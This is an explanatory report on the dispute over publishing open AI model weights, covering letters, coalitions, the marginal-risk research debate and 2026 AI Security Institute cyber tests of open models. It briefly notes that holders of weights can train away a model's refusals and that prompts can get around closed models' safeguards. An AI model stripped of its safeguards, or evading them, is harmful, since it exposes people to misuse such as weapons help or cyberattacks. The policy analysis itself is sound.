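# How the dispute over open AI weights changed alliances between AI safety advocates and other technology groups

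## What open weights are and which groups took sides

Open-weight AI models are models whose trained parameters, or "weights", anyone can download, run and alter. Since 2023 governments, companies, researchers and campaigners have argued over whether developers should publish the weights of the most powerful models. Free software advocates have found themselves on the same side as Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, while researchers who worry about AI causing mass deaths have been accused of serving the interests of OpenAI and Google. The sides have also changed over time, and in July 2026 OpenAI signed a letter in favour of open weights.

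### What a person can do with the weights

A language model turns a piece of text into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers using billions of stored values called weights, and converts the result into a guess at the next piece of text. The developer sets the weights by training the model. During training, the developer runs the model over an enormous number of examples and, when a guess is wrong, adjusts the weights slightly so that a similar guess would be less wrong.

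The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, studied open weights for President Biden in 2024. The study's chapter of definitions, *Background*, counts architecture, training data and training procedure, as well as weights, among the things that decide how well a model performs. The weights hold the result of the training. Meta used about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, published in July 2024. At two bytes per weight, the weights take up roughly 810 gigabytes, and a large part of the policy problem is that they fit on a portable hard drive.

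Users of a closed model never receive this file. They reach the model through its developer's website or app, or through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer sees the requests, can refuse them, can close an account, and can change or retire the model at any time. Somebody who holds the weights has none of these constraints. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential records to anyone. A team in Taiwan can train it further on Taiwanese text, a process called fine-tuning, which takes far less money, computing power and skill than training a model from scratch. Other users shrink the model by storing its weights less precisely (quantization) or removing some of them (pruning), or they merge several models into one. People in the field call the results derivative models.

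Users with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with, say, bomb-making, but these users can train the model to stop refusing and share the altered copy. NTIA notes that users can get around closed models' refusals too, with clever prompts and sometimes by fine-tuning through the API. In those cases, however, the developer can still monitor use and respond.

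After releasing a model's weights, the developer cannot shut off access to them. It can delete the files from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but anyone who has already downloaded them can still share them by other routes. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server, so there was no central copy to delete. NTIA thought legal tools such as takedown requests might have more effect on very large models than on small ones that run on a laptop, because very large models need data-centre hardware that few people own.

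Hardly anyone disputes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, or that modified versions are hard to trace. The 32 companies and trade bodies behind the July 2026 letter conceded both points, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Hedlin (2026) makes the same concession ("no 'kill switch'") in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, an essay that wants Washington to fund more American open models and argues that a US ban would leave the field to China. People disagree about how much the loss of control matters compared with what users gain. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on a blog with many readers in AI safety circles, describes the gain as ownership. It argues that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user,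 but that they also leave nobody able to keep criminals from using it.

### Degrees of openness

A developer can choose among many degrees of openness. It can offer only a chat window, or give the weights to vetted researchers but not to the public. It can publish the weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, though such terms are hard to enforce, or under one that forbids almost nothing. It can also publish the training code and data, which lets outsiders check how the model was made and, if they can afford it, rebuild it.

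*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) came out of a February 2024 meeting that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, held with Columbia University. It divides a model into datasets, code and weights, then divides those into smaller parts such as pre-training data, human preference data, evaluation code and weights saved partway through training. A developer can release or withhold each part separately, and each has its own licence and documentation. Basdevant and colleagues also found that earlier writers had measured openness in incompatible ways, some as a gradient, some as a score out of ten and some as a yes or no.

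Legislators who want a rule to exempt "open" models, or burden them, must define the term, and companies stand to gain or lose money depending on the definition. Anyone can download Llama's weights, but the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit, discloses far more about its own model, OLMo. Whether Llama should be called "open source", a stricter label than "open-weight", became a separate dispute.

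### GPT-2 and LLaMA

Two earlier episodes set the terms of the dispute. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but initially withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive material in bulk. It released a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the complete model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. In this approach, called staged release, the developer publishes a model in steps so that outsiders can study each version and problems can show up before the next one. The developer can stop at any step but cannot take back what it has already released.

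Meta tried a different compromise between open and closed release in February 2023 with LLaMA, the first of its Llama models. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta decided who got them. Less than two weeks later the weights leaked onto the internet; NTIA cites a report on it in The Verge dated 8 March 2023. Vetted access had depended on every recipient keeping the weights private, and one did not. People worried about misuse saw the leak as evidence that weights are hard to contain once a developer shares them. The leak also gave developers who could never have trained such a model one to work with.

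### The groups

Here, a coalition means groups that take the same side on a decision and coordinate to some degree, whatever their reasons. The definition doesn't require shared reasons because the groups below rarely had them.

Free software and open source groups had defended the right to study, change and share software for decades before the dispute over AI weights. The main ones are the Free Software Foundation, the Open Source Initiative (which maintains the accepted definition of open source software), the Linux Foundation and Mozilla. They want users to control the technology they run, and they want the term "open source" to keep its meaning. The second aim made Meta an awkward ally. The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta’s beef with the open-source AI community* quotes Stefano Maffulli, then head of the Open Source Initiative, saying that Zuckerberg was "really bullying the industry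 to follow his lead".

Builders of open models have the most obvious stake, since a ban would end their work. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) lists Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute and the research collective EleutherAI among those that had published weights. By September 2026, Hedlin wrote, most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, including DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Because an American law could not stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing, even some people who disliked the releases found the case for restriction weaker.

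Academics need open weights to study how a model works internally, because an API shows only inputs and outputs and few universities can afford to train a comparable model themselves. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton helped lead the argument that policy should consider marginal risk, meaning the danger that releasing weights adds to what closed models and existing technology already allow. But academics were divided, and some of the most famous machine learning researchers sided with the safety groups.

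Startups build products on open models they could not afford to train. Their investors were their most vocal advocates, above all Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the startup accelerator Y Combinator. a16z expects startups and researchers around the world to build on open tools because they are cheap to obtain and easy to modify. These investors had money on both sides, though. *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported that both firms owned stakes in OpenAI.

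Meta was the main advocate of open weights among the large companies. Zuckerberg's reasons, given in July 2024, were partly commercial. He said Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs and letting suppliers standardise on them, and he expected similar benefits from open models. IBM and Meta both belonged to the AI Alliance, an association of companies and research institutions that campaigned for open development. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sold access to closed models, so they had a commercial reason to keep those models' weights private. However, NTIA lists Google, along with Microsoft, among the companies that had published weights, "though not always their most advanced models".

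AI safety groups are organisations and researchers whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control and attacks that kill large numbers of people. Well-known examples include the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for AI Safety. The last group's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on the largest models. The center's head, Dan Hendrycks, put the chance that powerful AI would pose an existential risk in the coming years at 80 percent, according to Understanding AI. Anyone who believes that estimate will find it hard to accept that released weights can't be recalled. Safety groups also had allies outside the field. Fortune (2023) quoted the Center for Humane Technology, until then mostly a critic of social media, calling public release without guardrails "completely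 irresponsible".

### Baptists and bootleggers

People on each side soon began attributing the other's position to money. They drew on a theory that economist Bruce Yandle set out in 1983 in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. While reviewing federal regulations, Yandle had expected businesses to welcome his efforts to get rid of costly rules, but found that some feared he might succeed. He explained this using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because they have no legal competition that day.

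Sixteen years later, Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that lasting regulation needs both groups, one to supply the moral case and the other the resources. The details of a rule matter to the bootleggers, who want a ban on Sunday sales but would be ruined by a ban on Sunday drinking. His best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, including those burning coal that was already clean. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the producers of dirty eastern coal, because the rule took away their cleaner western rivals' advantage. The environmentalists could have been sincere, and need not even have spoken to the coal companies. The think tank R Street similarly says that such alliances "need not be cynical".

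Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, brought the theory into the AI debate in June 2023 and applied it more harshly. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) cast people who fear extinction as the Baptists and AI company chiefs as the bootleggers, who wanted a government-approved cartel protected from startups and open source. He also claimed that anyone paid to warn about AI was probably a bootlegger too, but by that reasoning so is nearly every professional advocate, including his own lobbyists. On a podcast the next month he said the lobbying aimed to protect big companies from open source specifically. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’* (Confino, 2023) reported that his firm declined to say which companies he meant. That autumn Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by name of "massive corporate lobbying".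 In 2024 two members of Andreessen's firm wrote in The Wall Street Journal that the "true purpose" of regulation presented as a safety measure was to suppress open source and hold back startups.

The charge applies equally to supporters of open weights. Andreessen sat on Meta's board. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* observed that his politics benefited his firm's huge AI portfolio, and called the AI Alliance little more than a lobbying operation. In Yandle's terms, which the newsletter did not use, sincere believers in free software would be the Baptists, and Meta and the investors would be the bootleggers.

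Neither version fits the record neatly. If safety rules favoured the closed companies, those companies should have wanted SB 1047. Yet Transformer found that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the other large AI companies were all either lobbying against the bill or members of trade groups that were. Membership is weak evidence, as the newsletter noted, since a company may not share all its trade group's positions. A defender of Andreessen could also answer, with Yandle, that bootleggers hold out for details that suit them, and this bill's did not. That answer may be correct, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because support and opposition now both count in its favour. A person's financial interest in a conclusion also does not make the conclusion false, as Andreessen conceded.

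### Four kinds of record

The groups' motives are mostly hidden, but there is evidence of their positions in open letters, comments to government agencies, bills and company conduct. An open letter shows who is willing to appear in public beside whom. But signing is easy, and a text that dozens of organisations can accept will usually be vague where they differ. Comments to an agency are a better source for reasons, because each organisation writes its own at length. The agency keeps them all in a public file called a docket; NTIA received 332 in 2024. They are still advocacy, written by people who know that rivals and regulators will read them. A bill is harder to keep vague, since it has to state which models it covers and who pays when something goes wrong. Comparing drafts shows what the sponsors were prepared to give up, but not why anyone voted for the bill. Company conduct includes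 which weights a company publishes, which it keeps, and whom it pays to lobby. This is stronger evidence than a signature because it costs real money, but it can be ambiguous. A company that publishes its second-best model and sells its best may believe in openness or may have found a cheap way to undercut a competitor, and the release looks the same in both cases.

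## Open letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published the year's best-known AI letter, dated 22 March 2023, before many people had an opinion about open weights. It asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that they included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and three researchers from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded.

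The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked for a pause in training. Emad Mostaque signed it, although he had co-founded Stability AI, which made its name by releasing the weights of an image generator, Stable Diffusion. His signature is less odd than it now looks, because a company could have complied and still published the weights of every model it already had. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it did not want to halt AI research in general and warned that its answers did not necessarily reflect the signers' views. Mostaque and Yoshua Bengio, who also signed, agreed on the pause but probably not on much else.

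### Brussels and the Senate

LAION, a German non-profit that publishes very large datasets, wrote the first of these letters in defence of open models. LAION's *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023) announced the letter on 28 April, while the European Parliament was settling its version of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. LAION was worried about the planned rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers build on.

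In *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, LAION asked for rules that open source researchers could reasonably comply with, if necessary by exempting open models from duties meant for closed models sold as a service. It also wanted requirements proportionate to a model's actual risk, and public supercomputers on which researchers could study open models. It argued first that openness helps safety, because outsiders who have the data, code and model can audit it and work on countermeasures. It also argued that Europe would otherwise depend on a handful of foreign firms, which would have been a hard argument for Meta, a US company, to make.

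ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers, and the German AI Association, which has more than 400 member companies, backed LAION's letter, as did 27 individuals, most of them professors. One was Robin Rombach, who co-developed Stable Diffusion, the main product of Mostaque's company. Mostaque had signed the pause letter about five weeks earlier. The two positions were compatible, because the pause would not have affected a model of Stable Diffusion's size, and LAION also wanted public facilities to test the highest-risk systems under tight security.

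The American argument was about Meta. On 6 June, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the LLaMA leak. In the letter, published by Hawley's Senate office (2023), they asked how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing the model, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get a copy. They named spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment as harms, rather than the extinction scenarios behind the pause letter. They did not ask Meta to stop, but wrote that its choice raised "important and complicated questions" about when open release is appropriate, according to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*.

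Open source advocates still took the Senate letter to Meta as a threat. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak* pointed out that three weeks earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified before the same subcommittee and agreed with calls for a new AI regulator. The timing alone does not show that OpenAI was involved in the letter. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the letter a "nasty gram". He thought officials disliked open source because it is hard to control, and that some sellers of proprietary software would rather see it disappear. Thierer, a conservative critic of regulation, was now making the same complaint as open source developers.

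Meanwhile the European groups had begun to work together. On 2 May, Open Future, a think tank that promotes open access to knowledge and technology, had responded to LAION's letter with *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023), which repeated its earlier complaint that policymakers were ignoring the draft's effect on open development. On 26 July it released a joint paper with LAION, GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Creative Commons, which publishes copyright licences. Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023) said it was a response to the Parliament's new rules for foundation models and was meant for the negotiations among the EU institutions that autumn. According to a commenter on the LessWrong thread *Specific arguments against open source LLMs*, EleutherAI and Open Future co-wrote the paper, while LAION signed it.

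EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* is much more specific than the other texts of 2023. The six groups went through the draft Act, citing articles by number, and proposed five changes. Among other things, they wanted the law to state that people who jointly build a component and put it in a public repository do not thereby take on the Act's duties. They also wanted the research exemption to allow limited tests in real-world conditions, and the rules for foundation models to treat open development differently from closed.

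The six groups also gave an example of openness helping to expose a harm. The photo app Lensa, which used Stable Diffusion, had been producing sexualised pictures of women. The model's training images were public, so a reporter could search them and find specific pictures that encouraged this. It is a good example, but it concerns bias in a model that was already in wide use. It doesn't address what happens before anybody finds a fault, which would matter to someone worried that a model might help make a weapon. The groups conceded that openness was not enough by itself and that AI needed regulation.

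GitHub's presence is a warning against sorting the groups by owner. It belongs to Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest backer.

### The protest at Meta's office

LAION sent the Parliament a second letter, *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023), on 21 September, again with ELLIS's backing. It argued that open source AI is more secure than closed AI because people all over the world look for vulnerabilities and fix them, as they do with the Linux operating system. On 29 September, protesters outside Meta's building in San Francisco argued nearly the opposite.

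Holly Elmore, a campaigner for a pause in AI development, organised the protest and announced it in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)*. She argued that safeguards on published weights do not last because users can remove them, and that later models will have more dangerous abilities. She demanded that Meta stop publishing weights, take AI risks seriously and accept responsibility for harms its models cause. In a press notice published in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), she called Meta the only top laboratory that planned to keep releasing weights.

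LAION had in mind the many users who want a model to work properly and will report a flaw or install a fix, while Elmore had in mind the few who want a model to have such flaws. Both can be right about their own group, in which case they disagree about how much damage the few can do with a given model. A sympathetic reader objected to Elmore's claim that Meta's models were "fundamentally unsafe". The reader wrote that current models were not dangerous on the scale that worried most AI safety people, and that she should say plainly that she was protesting against a policy because of what future models might do.

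One version of the announcement also included a demand that Meta stop "free-riding on the goodwill of the open-source community". Free software groups had the same grievance and could conceivably have allied with the protesters on this point, but there is little sign that they did in 2023. beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*, an extract from a magazine report on the event, contrasts the protesters with people who thought openness was the only way to trust the technology.

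### The Mozilla statement

Mozilla published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* on 31 October 2023, a day after President Biden signed an executive order on AI and a day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit. The page lists 82 signers with their affiliations and gives a total of 1,821 signatures. *A Third Way on AI*, a Mozilla post of 7 November 2023, put the number at over 1,500, so more than four-fifths of the signatures came in about the first week. This suggests a campaign timed for the summit more than a movement that kept recruiting.

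The 82 signatories were an unusual mixture. They included free software and free culture advocates such as Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, Brian Behlendorf of the Linux Foundation, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Jimmy Wales of Wikipedia. Academics such as Princeton's Arvind Narayanan signed, as did three people from Mistral, including its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and two from Hugging Face. Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta and Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz signed alongside people who had spent years criticising large technology companies, among them Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute. Two serving ministers, from France and Taiwan, also signed. No signatory listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Microsoft as an affiliation.

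A shared claim about safety united the signers. They admitted that people can abuse open models, but said that people abuse closed ones too and that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". They argued that open research would help people understand AI's harms, give regulators better tools and let new developers in. In the spring, safety arguments had come mostly from people who wanted restrictions. Now anyone who called for restrictions on safety grounds had to answer well-known security experts and researchers who wanted openness on the same grounds.

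The argument has gaps, however. Abuse of closed models shows that they are not safe, but it does not show that open models add no danger. The appeal to scrutiny comes from software, where a reader of the source code can usually work out what a program does. EleutherAI and its partners had explained in July that models are different because an outsider also needs to know how the developer trained a model, and on what data, to understand it. LeCun signed the letter, but his employer, Meta, published Llama's weights without the training data, so its releases allowed only part of the scrutiny on which the letter's safety argument relied.

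The signers did not have to address any of this because the letter is so general. It does not contain the word "weights" or name any law or model, and the signers wrote that they held different views on how developers should manage and release open source AI. Someone who wanted Meta to hold back its most dangerous future model could have signed in good conscience. Mozilla did not oversell the letter, describing it in its own post as "just that — a letter".

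### The letter to Biden

On 3 November, Andreessen Horowitz published a letter to Biden objecting to the treatment of open source in his executive order on AI. LeCun signed it, his second open letter in four days. Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, later said that parts of the order, including its approach to open source, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024).

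Mozilla took the other side. It was happy to see its own ideas in the executive order and welcomed the instruction to the Commerce Department to collect views on the risks and benefits of open weights. Narayanan, who had signed Mozilla's statement, was also fairly relaxed about the order. *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, which he wrote with Kapoor and Bommasani, called it good news on paper, with the details still to come. So people who had agreed in general terms on 31 October judged an actual policy differently within about a week.

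The Andreessen Horowitz letter also shows that a signature can be weak evidence of what a signer believes. Its signers stated that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes, whose reasoning nobody can follow, and that this ensured the integrity of open models. Researchers who study the insides of models said this was false, and it was. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the Senate, later admitted that it was untrue. The programmer John Carmack, one of about fifteen signers, said he "hadn't proofread" the statement and did not care much about that issue. These details come from If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page by committed opponents of the firm's position, but Casado and Carmack made the admissions themselves.

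Carmack replied that he supported open source AI and signed a letter in favour of it when somebody sent it to him. Many people on every side probably treat open letters this way. If so, a list of signatures shows which conclusion the signers liked, but not whether they accept the reasons given for it.

### The AI Alliance

On 5 December Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, which required more of its members than signing a letter. It listed 57 organisations, including Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, Stability AI, NASA, CERN and many universities. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business were missing, as TechTarget's *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance to promote open AI* noted. When asked which "very small number of institutions" had dominated the past year's talk about AI, IBM's research head Darío Gil answered "You know who", Weiss reported in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others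 launch alliance* (2023).

The founders promised shared safety benchmarks, open models for science and for many languages, teaching materials, and a "vibrant" market in AI chips. The last aim had little to do with the freedom to study software. AMD, Intel and Cerebras sell chips that compete with those of Nvidia, which was not a member. IBM and Dell sell machines and services to businesses that might prefer to run their own models. The commitment to openness also left room for closed models, since Meta's Nick Clegg said the group's work would help "whether models are shared openly or not".

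In March, Mostaque signed the letter asking for a pause, and by December his company, Stability AI, belonged to the main industry group for open development. The two actions were compatible, so he did not need to change his mind to take both.

### Which groups were working together

The table shows which organisations appear on more than one list. In the October column, "yes" means that at least one of the 82 people named on Mozilla's page gave that affiliation, not necessarily that the organisation itself signed.

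| Organisation | EU AI Act paper (July) | Mozilla statement (October) | AI Alliance founding list (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | yes | yes | yes |
| LAION | yes | yes | no |
| EleutherAI | yes | yes | no |
| Creative Commons | yes | yes | no |
| Open Future | yes | yes | no |
| GitHub | yes | no | no |
| Meta | no | yes | yes |
| Linux Foundation | no | yes | yes |
| Mozilla | no | yes | no |
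| Andreessen Horowitz | no | yes | no |
| IBM | no | no | yes |

Only Hugging Face appears on all three lists. Five of the six groups behind the July paper, including Hugging Face, had people on Mozilla's October list. The other four of these five did not join Meta and IBM's organisation, though the lists do not show whether they chose to stay out or were not invited. There were therefore at least two networks. One consisted of non-profits and small research groups that wrote detailed amendments together, and the other was an industry body that included universities. Members of both signed Mozilla's letter, which required nothing difficult of either network.

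The July paper is the clearest case of a coalition among these texts, because six organisations agreed on its wording article by article and timed it for a particular negotiation. The AI Alliance is the next clearest. It planned a governing board and working groups from the start, though Gil admitted that the governance was unfinished, and it later set up a working group on policy advocacy. Andreessen Horowitz gathered famous names for its letter quickly, but there is little sign that the signers worked on it.

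Mozilla organised the 82 people, eight of whom were its own staff or fellows. Some of them kept working with Mozilla. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, had signed in October, and in March 2024 her organisation and Mozilla led a joint letter urging the White House and Congress to be very careful about regulating the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024). Camille François of Columbia, the first name on the October list, helped write the framework that came out of Mozilla's February 2024 meeting on openness. This working relationship involved far fewer than 1,821 people.

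The people who feared open weights had no comparable letter. Of the year's letters and events, only Elmore's protest asked a company to stop publishing weights. The senators asked questions, and the pause letter, though widely signed, called for a pause in training more powerful models.

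## Research papers and tests on the risk of release

People who feared open weights had a research paper to support them in 2023, though they circulated no letter of their own. That autumn, Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI and many co-authors published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that openness had been good for software and for most AI so far. But they expected that some models would soon be capable enough for the harm from misuse to outweigh the benefits, and they thought developers should not publish the weights of those models, at least at first. They also proposed alternatives to publishing weights. Developers could commission audits or give researchers deeper access than ordinary customers get so that outsiders could check a model, and they could release it in stages to allow wide use.

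Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues gave the best-known answer in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, published in February 2024. They agreed with Seger's group that developers lose control of released weights, but they wanted evidence of marginal risk, the danger that a release adds compared with closed models and older technology such as web search.

The two papers differ mainly on the burden of proof. Seger and colleagues would hold a model back based on a forecast. Kapoor and colleagues wanted governments to fund independent research first and consider intervening only if the added risk proved significant. Even then, their example of an intervention was to strengthen the likely targets of an attack. They also warned against holding developers liable for what others do with a model, as Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed in September 2023, because the developer of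 an open model cannot control how others use it. Bommasani and others had made this argument in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a December 2023 Stanford brief that became a *Science* article in 2024.

### The six steps, applied to software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues based their six-step method on threat modelling, a practice from computer security. They applied every step to two kinds of misuse. One was automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker uses software to look for flaws in other software.

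The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers might be lone hackers, small groups or states. The analyst then describes the risk that exists without open models, which in this case was already considerable because attackers had long had automated tools. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it fail. Attackers also have an advantage because they need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to worry about all of them.

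The analyst then lists the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that a single flaw does not expose everything, run the same search tools on their own code, and pay outsiders who report bugs.

The fourth step, the evidence that open models add to the risk, matters most to the argument. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in using open models to find software flaws. Sellers on the dark web advertised AI tools for this purpose, but it was unclear whether the tools used open models. The researchers also doubted that closed models were much safer in this respect. Security teams routinely look for flaws too, so a developer who can see every request still has to guess which users mean harm.

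The analyst then asks how easily people could defend against any new risk. Researchers had already used language models to extend OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool, and Kapoor and colleagues thought defenders would gain more than attackers because they have better access to their own systems. The last step is to state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and spend money on using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

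On those terms, the researchers judged the marginal risk to be low. They reached the opposite conclusion in their other case, fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had already caused documented harm and were simple enough to run on a phone, and developers could do little about copies already in circulation. The method therefore does not always favour release. In this case, however, the researchers thought it was too late to contain the models, and they recommended acting against the images and the people who distribute specialised tools.

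### How earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to assess seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different danger. The table lists the steps each study left out.

| Danger | Steps missing from the study |
|---|---|
| Targeted scam emails | Existing defences, added risk, uncertainty |
| Cyberattacks (Seger and colleagues) | Existing risk, added risk, uncertainty |
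| Disinformation | Existing defences, added risk |
| Biological weapons | Existing risk, added risk, ease of defence, uncertainty |
| Voice-cloning scams | None |
| Non-consensual sexual images | Existing defences, uncertainty |
| Child sexual abuse material | None |

A study could also cover a step only in part, and the researchers judged six of the seven studies incomplete. Four offered no evidence of added risk. The researchers said an incomplete study was not necessarily flawed, but that it could not show by itself that open models had made society less safe.

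For example, the biology study found that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the same information was already on the internet. They cited two studies from early 2024 in which a language model did not significantly help people find such information, compared with internet access alone. They added that a lack of information might not be an attacker's main obstacle.

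### Why the method attracted allies

The paper had 25 authors. Most worked at universities, including Princeton, Stanford, MIT and Berkeley. Others came from Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Mozilla, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Open Source Initiative. They stated that their views did not necessarily reflect those of their employers. Still, the list included people from both of the 2023 networks. GitHub, Hugging Face and EleutherAI had written amendments to the EU's AI Act together, and Meta had founded the AI Alliance with IBM.

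Groups that disagreed about the danger of open models could still agree on a method for assessing it. A researcher who suspected that open models would one day be dangerous could endorse the six steps alongside a company that expected to publish weights indefinitely. The method gave academics a research programme and a reason for governments to fund it. Open source bodies benefited because it moved the burden of proof to those who wanted restrictions. Companies that published weights could give regulators an answer that did not depend on trusting the company. The Mozilla statement had only observed that people abuse closed models too, and the paper turned that observation into a comparison that others could check. Commenters to NTIA, and then the agency itself, soon adopted the idea.

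The paper was probably also easier to join because a footnote set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative. This meant the method had little to offer on loss of control, the danger many AI safety groups feared most. But the two camps were still in contact. Kapoor and colleagues thanked Helen Toner, a co-author of the 2018 paper *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, for extensive feedback.

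The method required less evidence of benefits than of risks. Kapoor and colleagues argued that open weights spread power, help science and increase competition, but admitted that the economic benefits were "largely undocumented" and wanted competition regulators to measure them. Developers could keep publishing in the meantime, so a lack of evidence on both sides favoured release.

### The objection about later models

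Seger and colleagues had written about models that nobody had yet built, so their work was likely to rate poorly under a method that requires evidence. Safety advocates mainly object that low risk from today's models is weak evidence about next year's, and that the weights may already be public by the time better evidence arrives. Holly Elmore's protest outside Meta had rested on the same worry. Kapoor and colleagues accepted part of it, limiting their conclusion on software flaws to the "current" risk and writing that their framework could not account for dangers that nobody had thought of. A study could still look ahead and do well, as the voice-cloning paper did. It dated from 2019 and was one of the two that addressed every step of the framework.

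The objection to releasing weights rests mainly on the fact that release is permanent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) set out the reasoning in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Once a developer publishes the weights, it permanently loses its means of stopping misuse. A developer can correct an underestimate of a closed model's risk, but an estimate for an open model has to remain accurate for as long as copies exist, including copies that other people have improved.

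Defences improve too, and an old model that finds flaws in old software becomes less dangerous as people fix those flaws. This argument works fairly well for cyberattacks but is much weaker for biological weapons, because nobody can patch the human body the way they patch software.

The choice of baseline is also a problem. If each new open model only has to be no riskier than what people can already download, every release makes the next one look harmless, and small steps can add up to a large one. Kapoor and colleagues allowed for several baselines, including a closed release of the same model, but an analyst who picks only the most convenient one can get almost any answer.

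### The AI Security Institute's estimate

By 2026, researchers could compare open and closed models directly. AISI tested two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in two ways to estimate how long open models take to match closed ones at hacking.

The first test had 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a compiled program does. A technically minded beginner could do the easiest 18, while the hardest eight would normally need ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

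The second kind of test used simulated networks, in which a model had to carry out a whole attack on its own. In one, the attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that came out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then.

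The estimate of four to seven months comes from combining the two results for GLM-5.2. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI trusted the network result less because it rested on fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so success there does not mean a model would succeed against a well-defended company. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thought it had probably underrated them slightly. Safeguards barely interfered with the testing.

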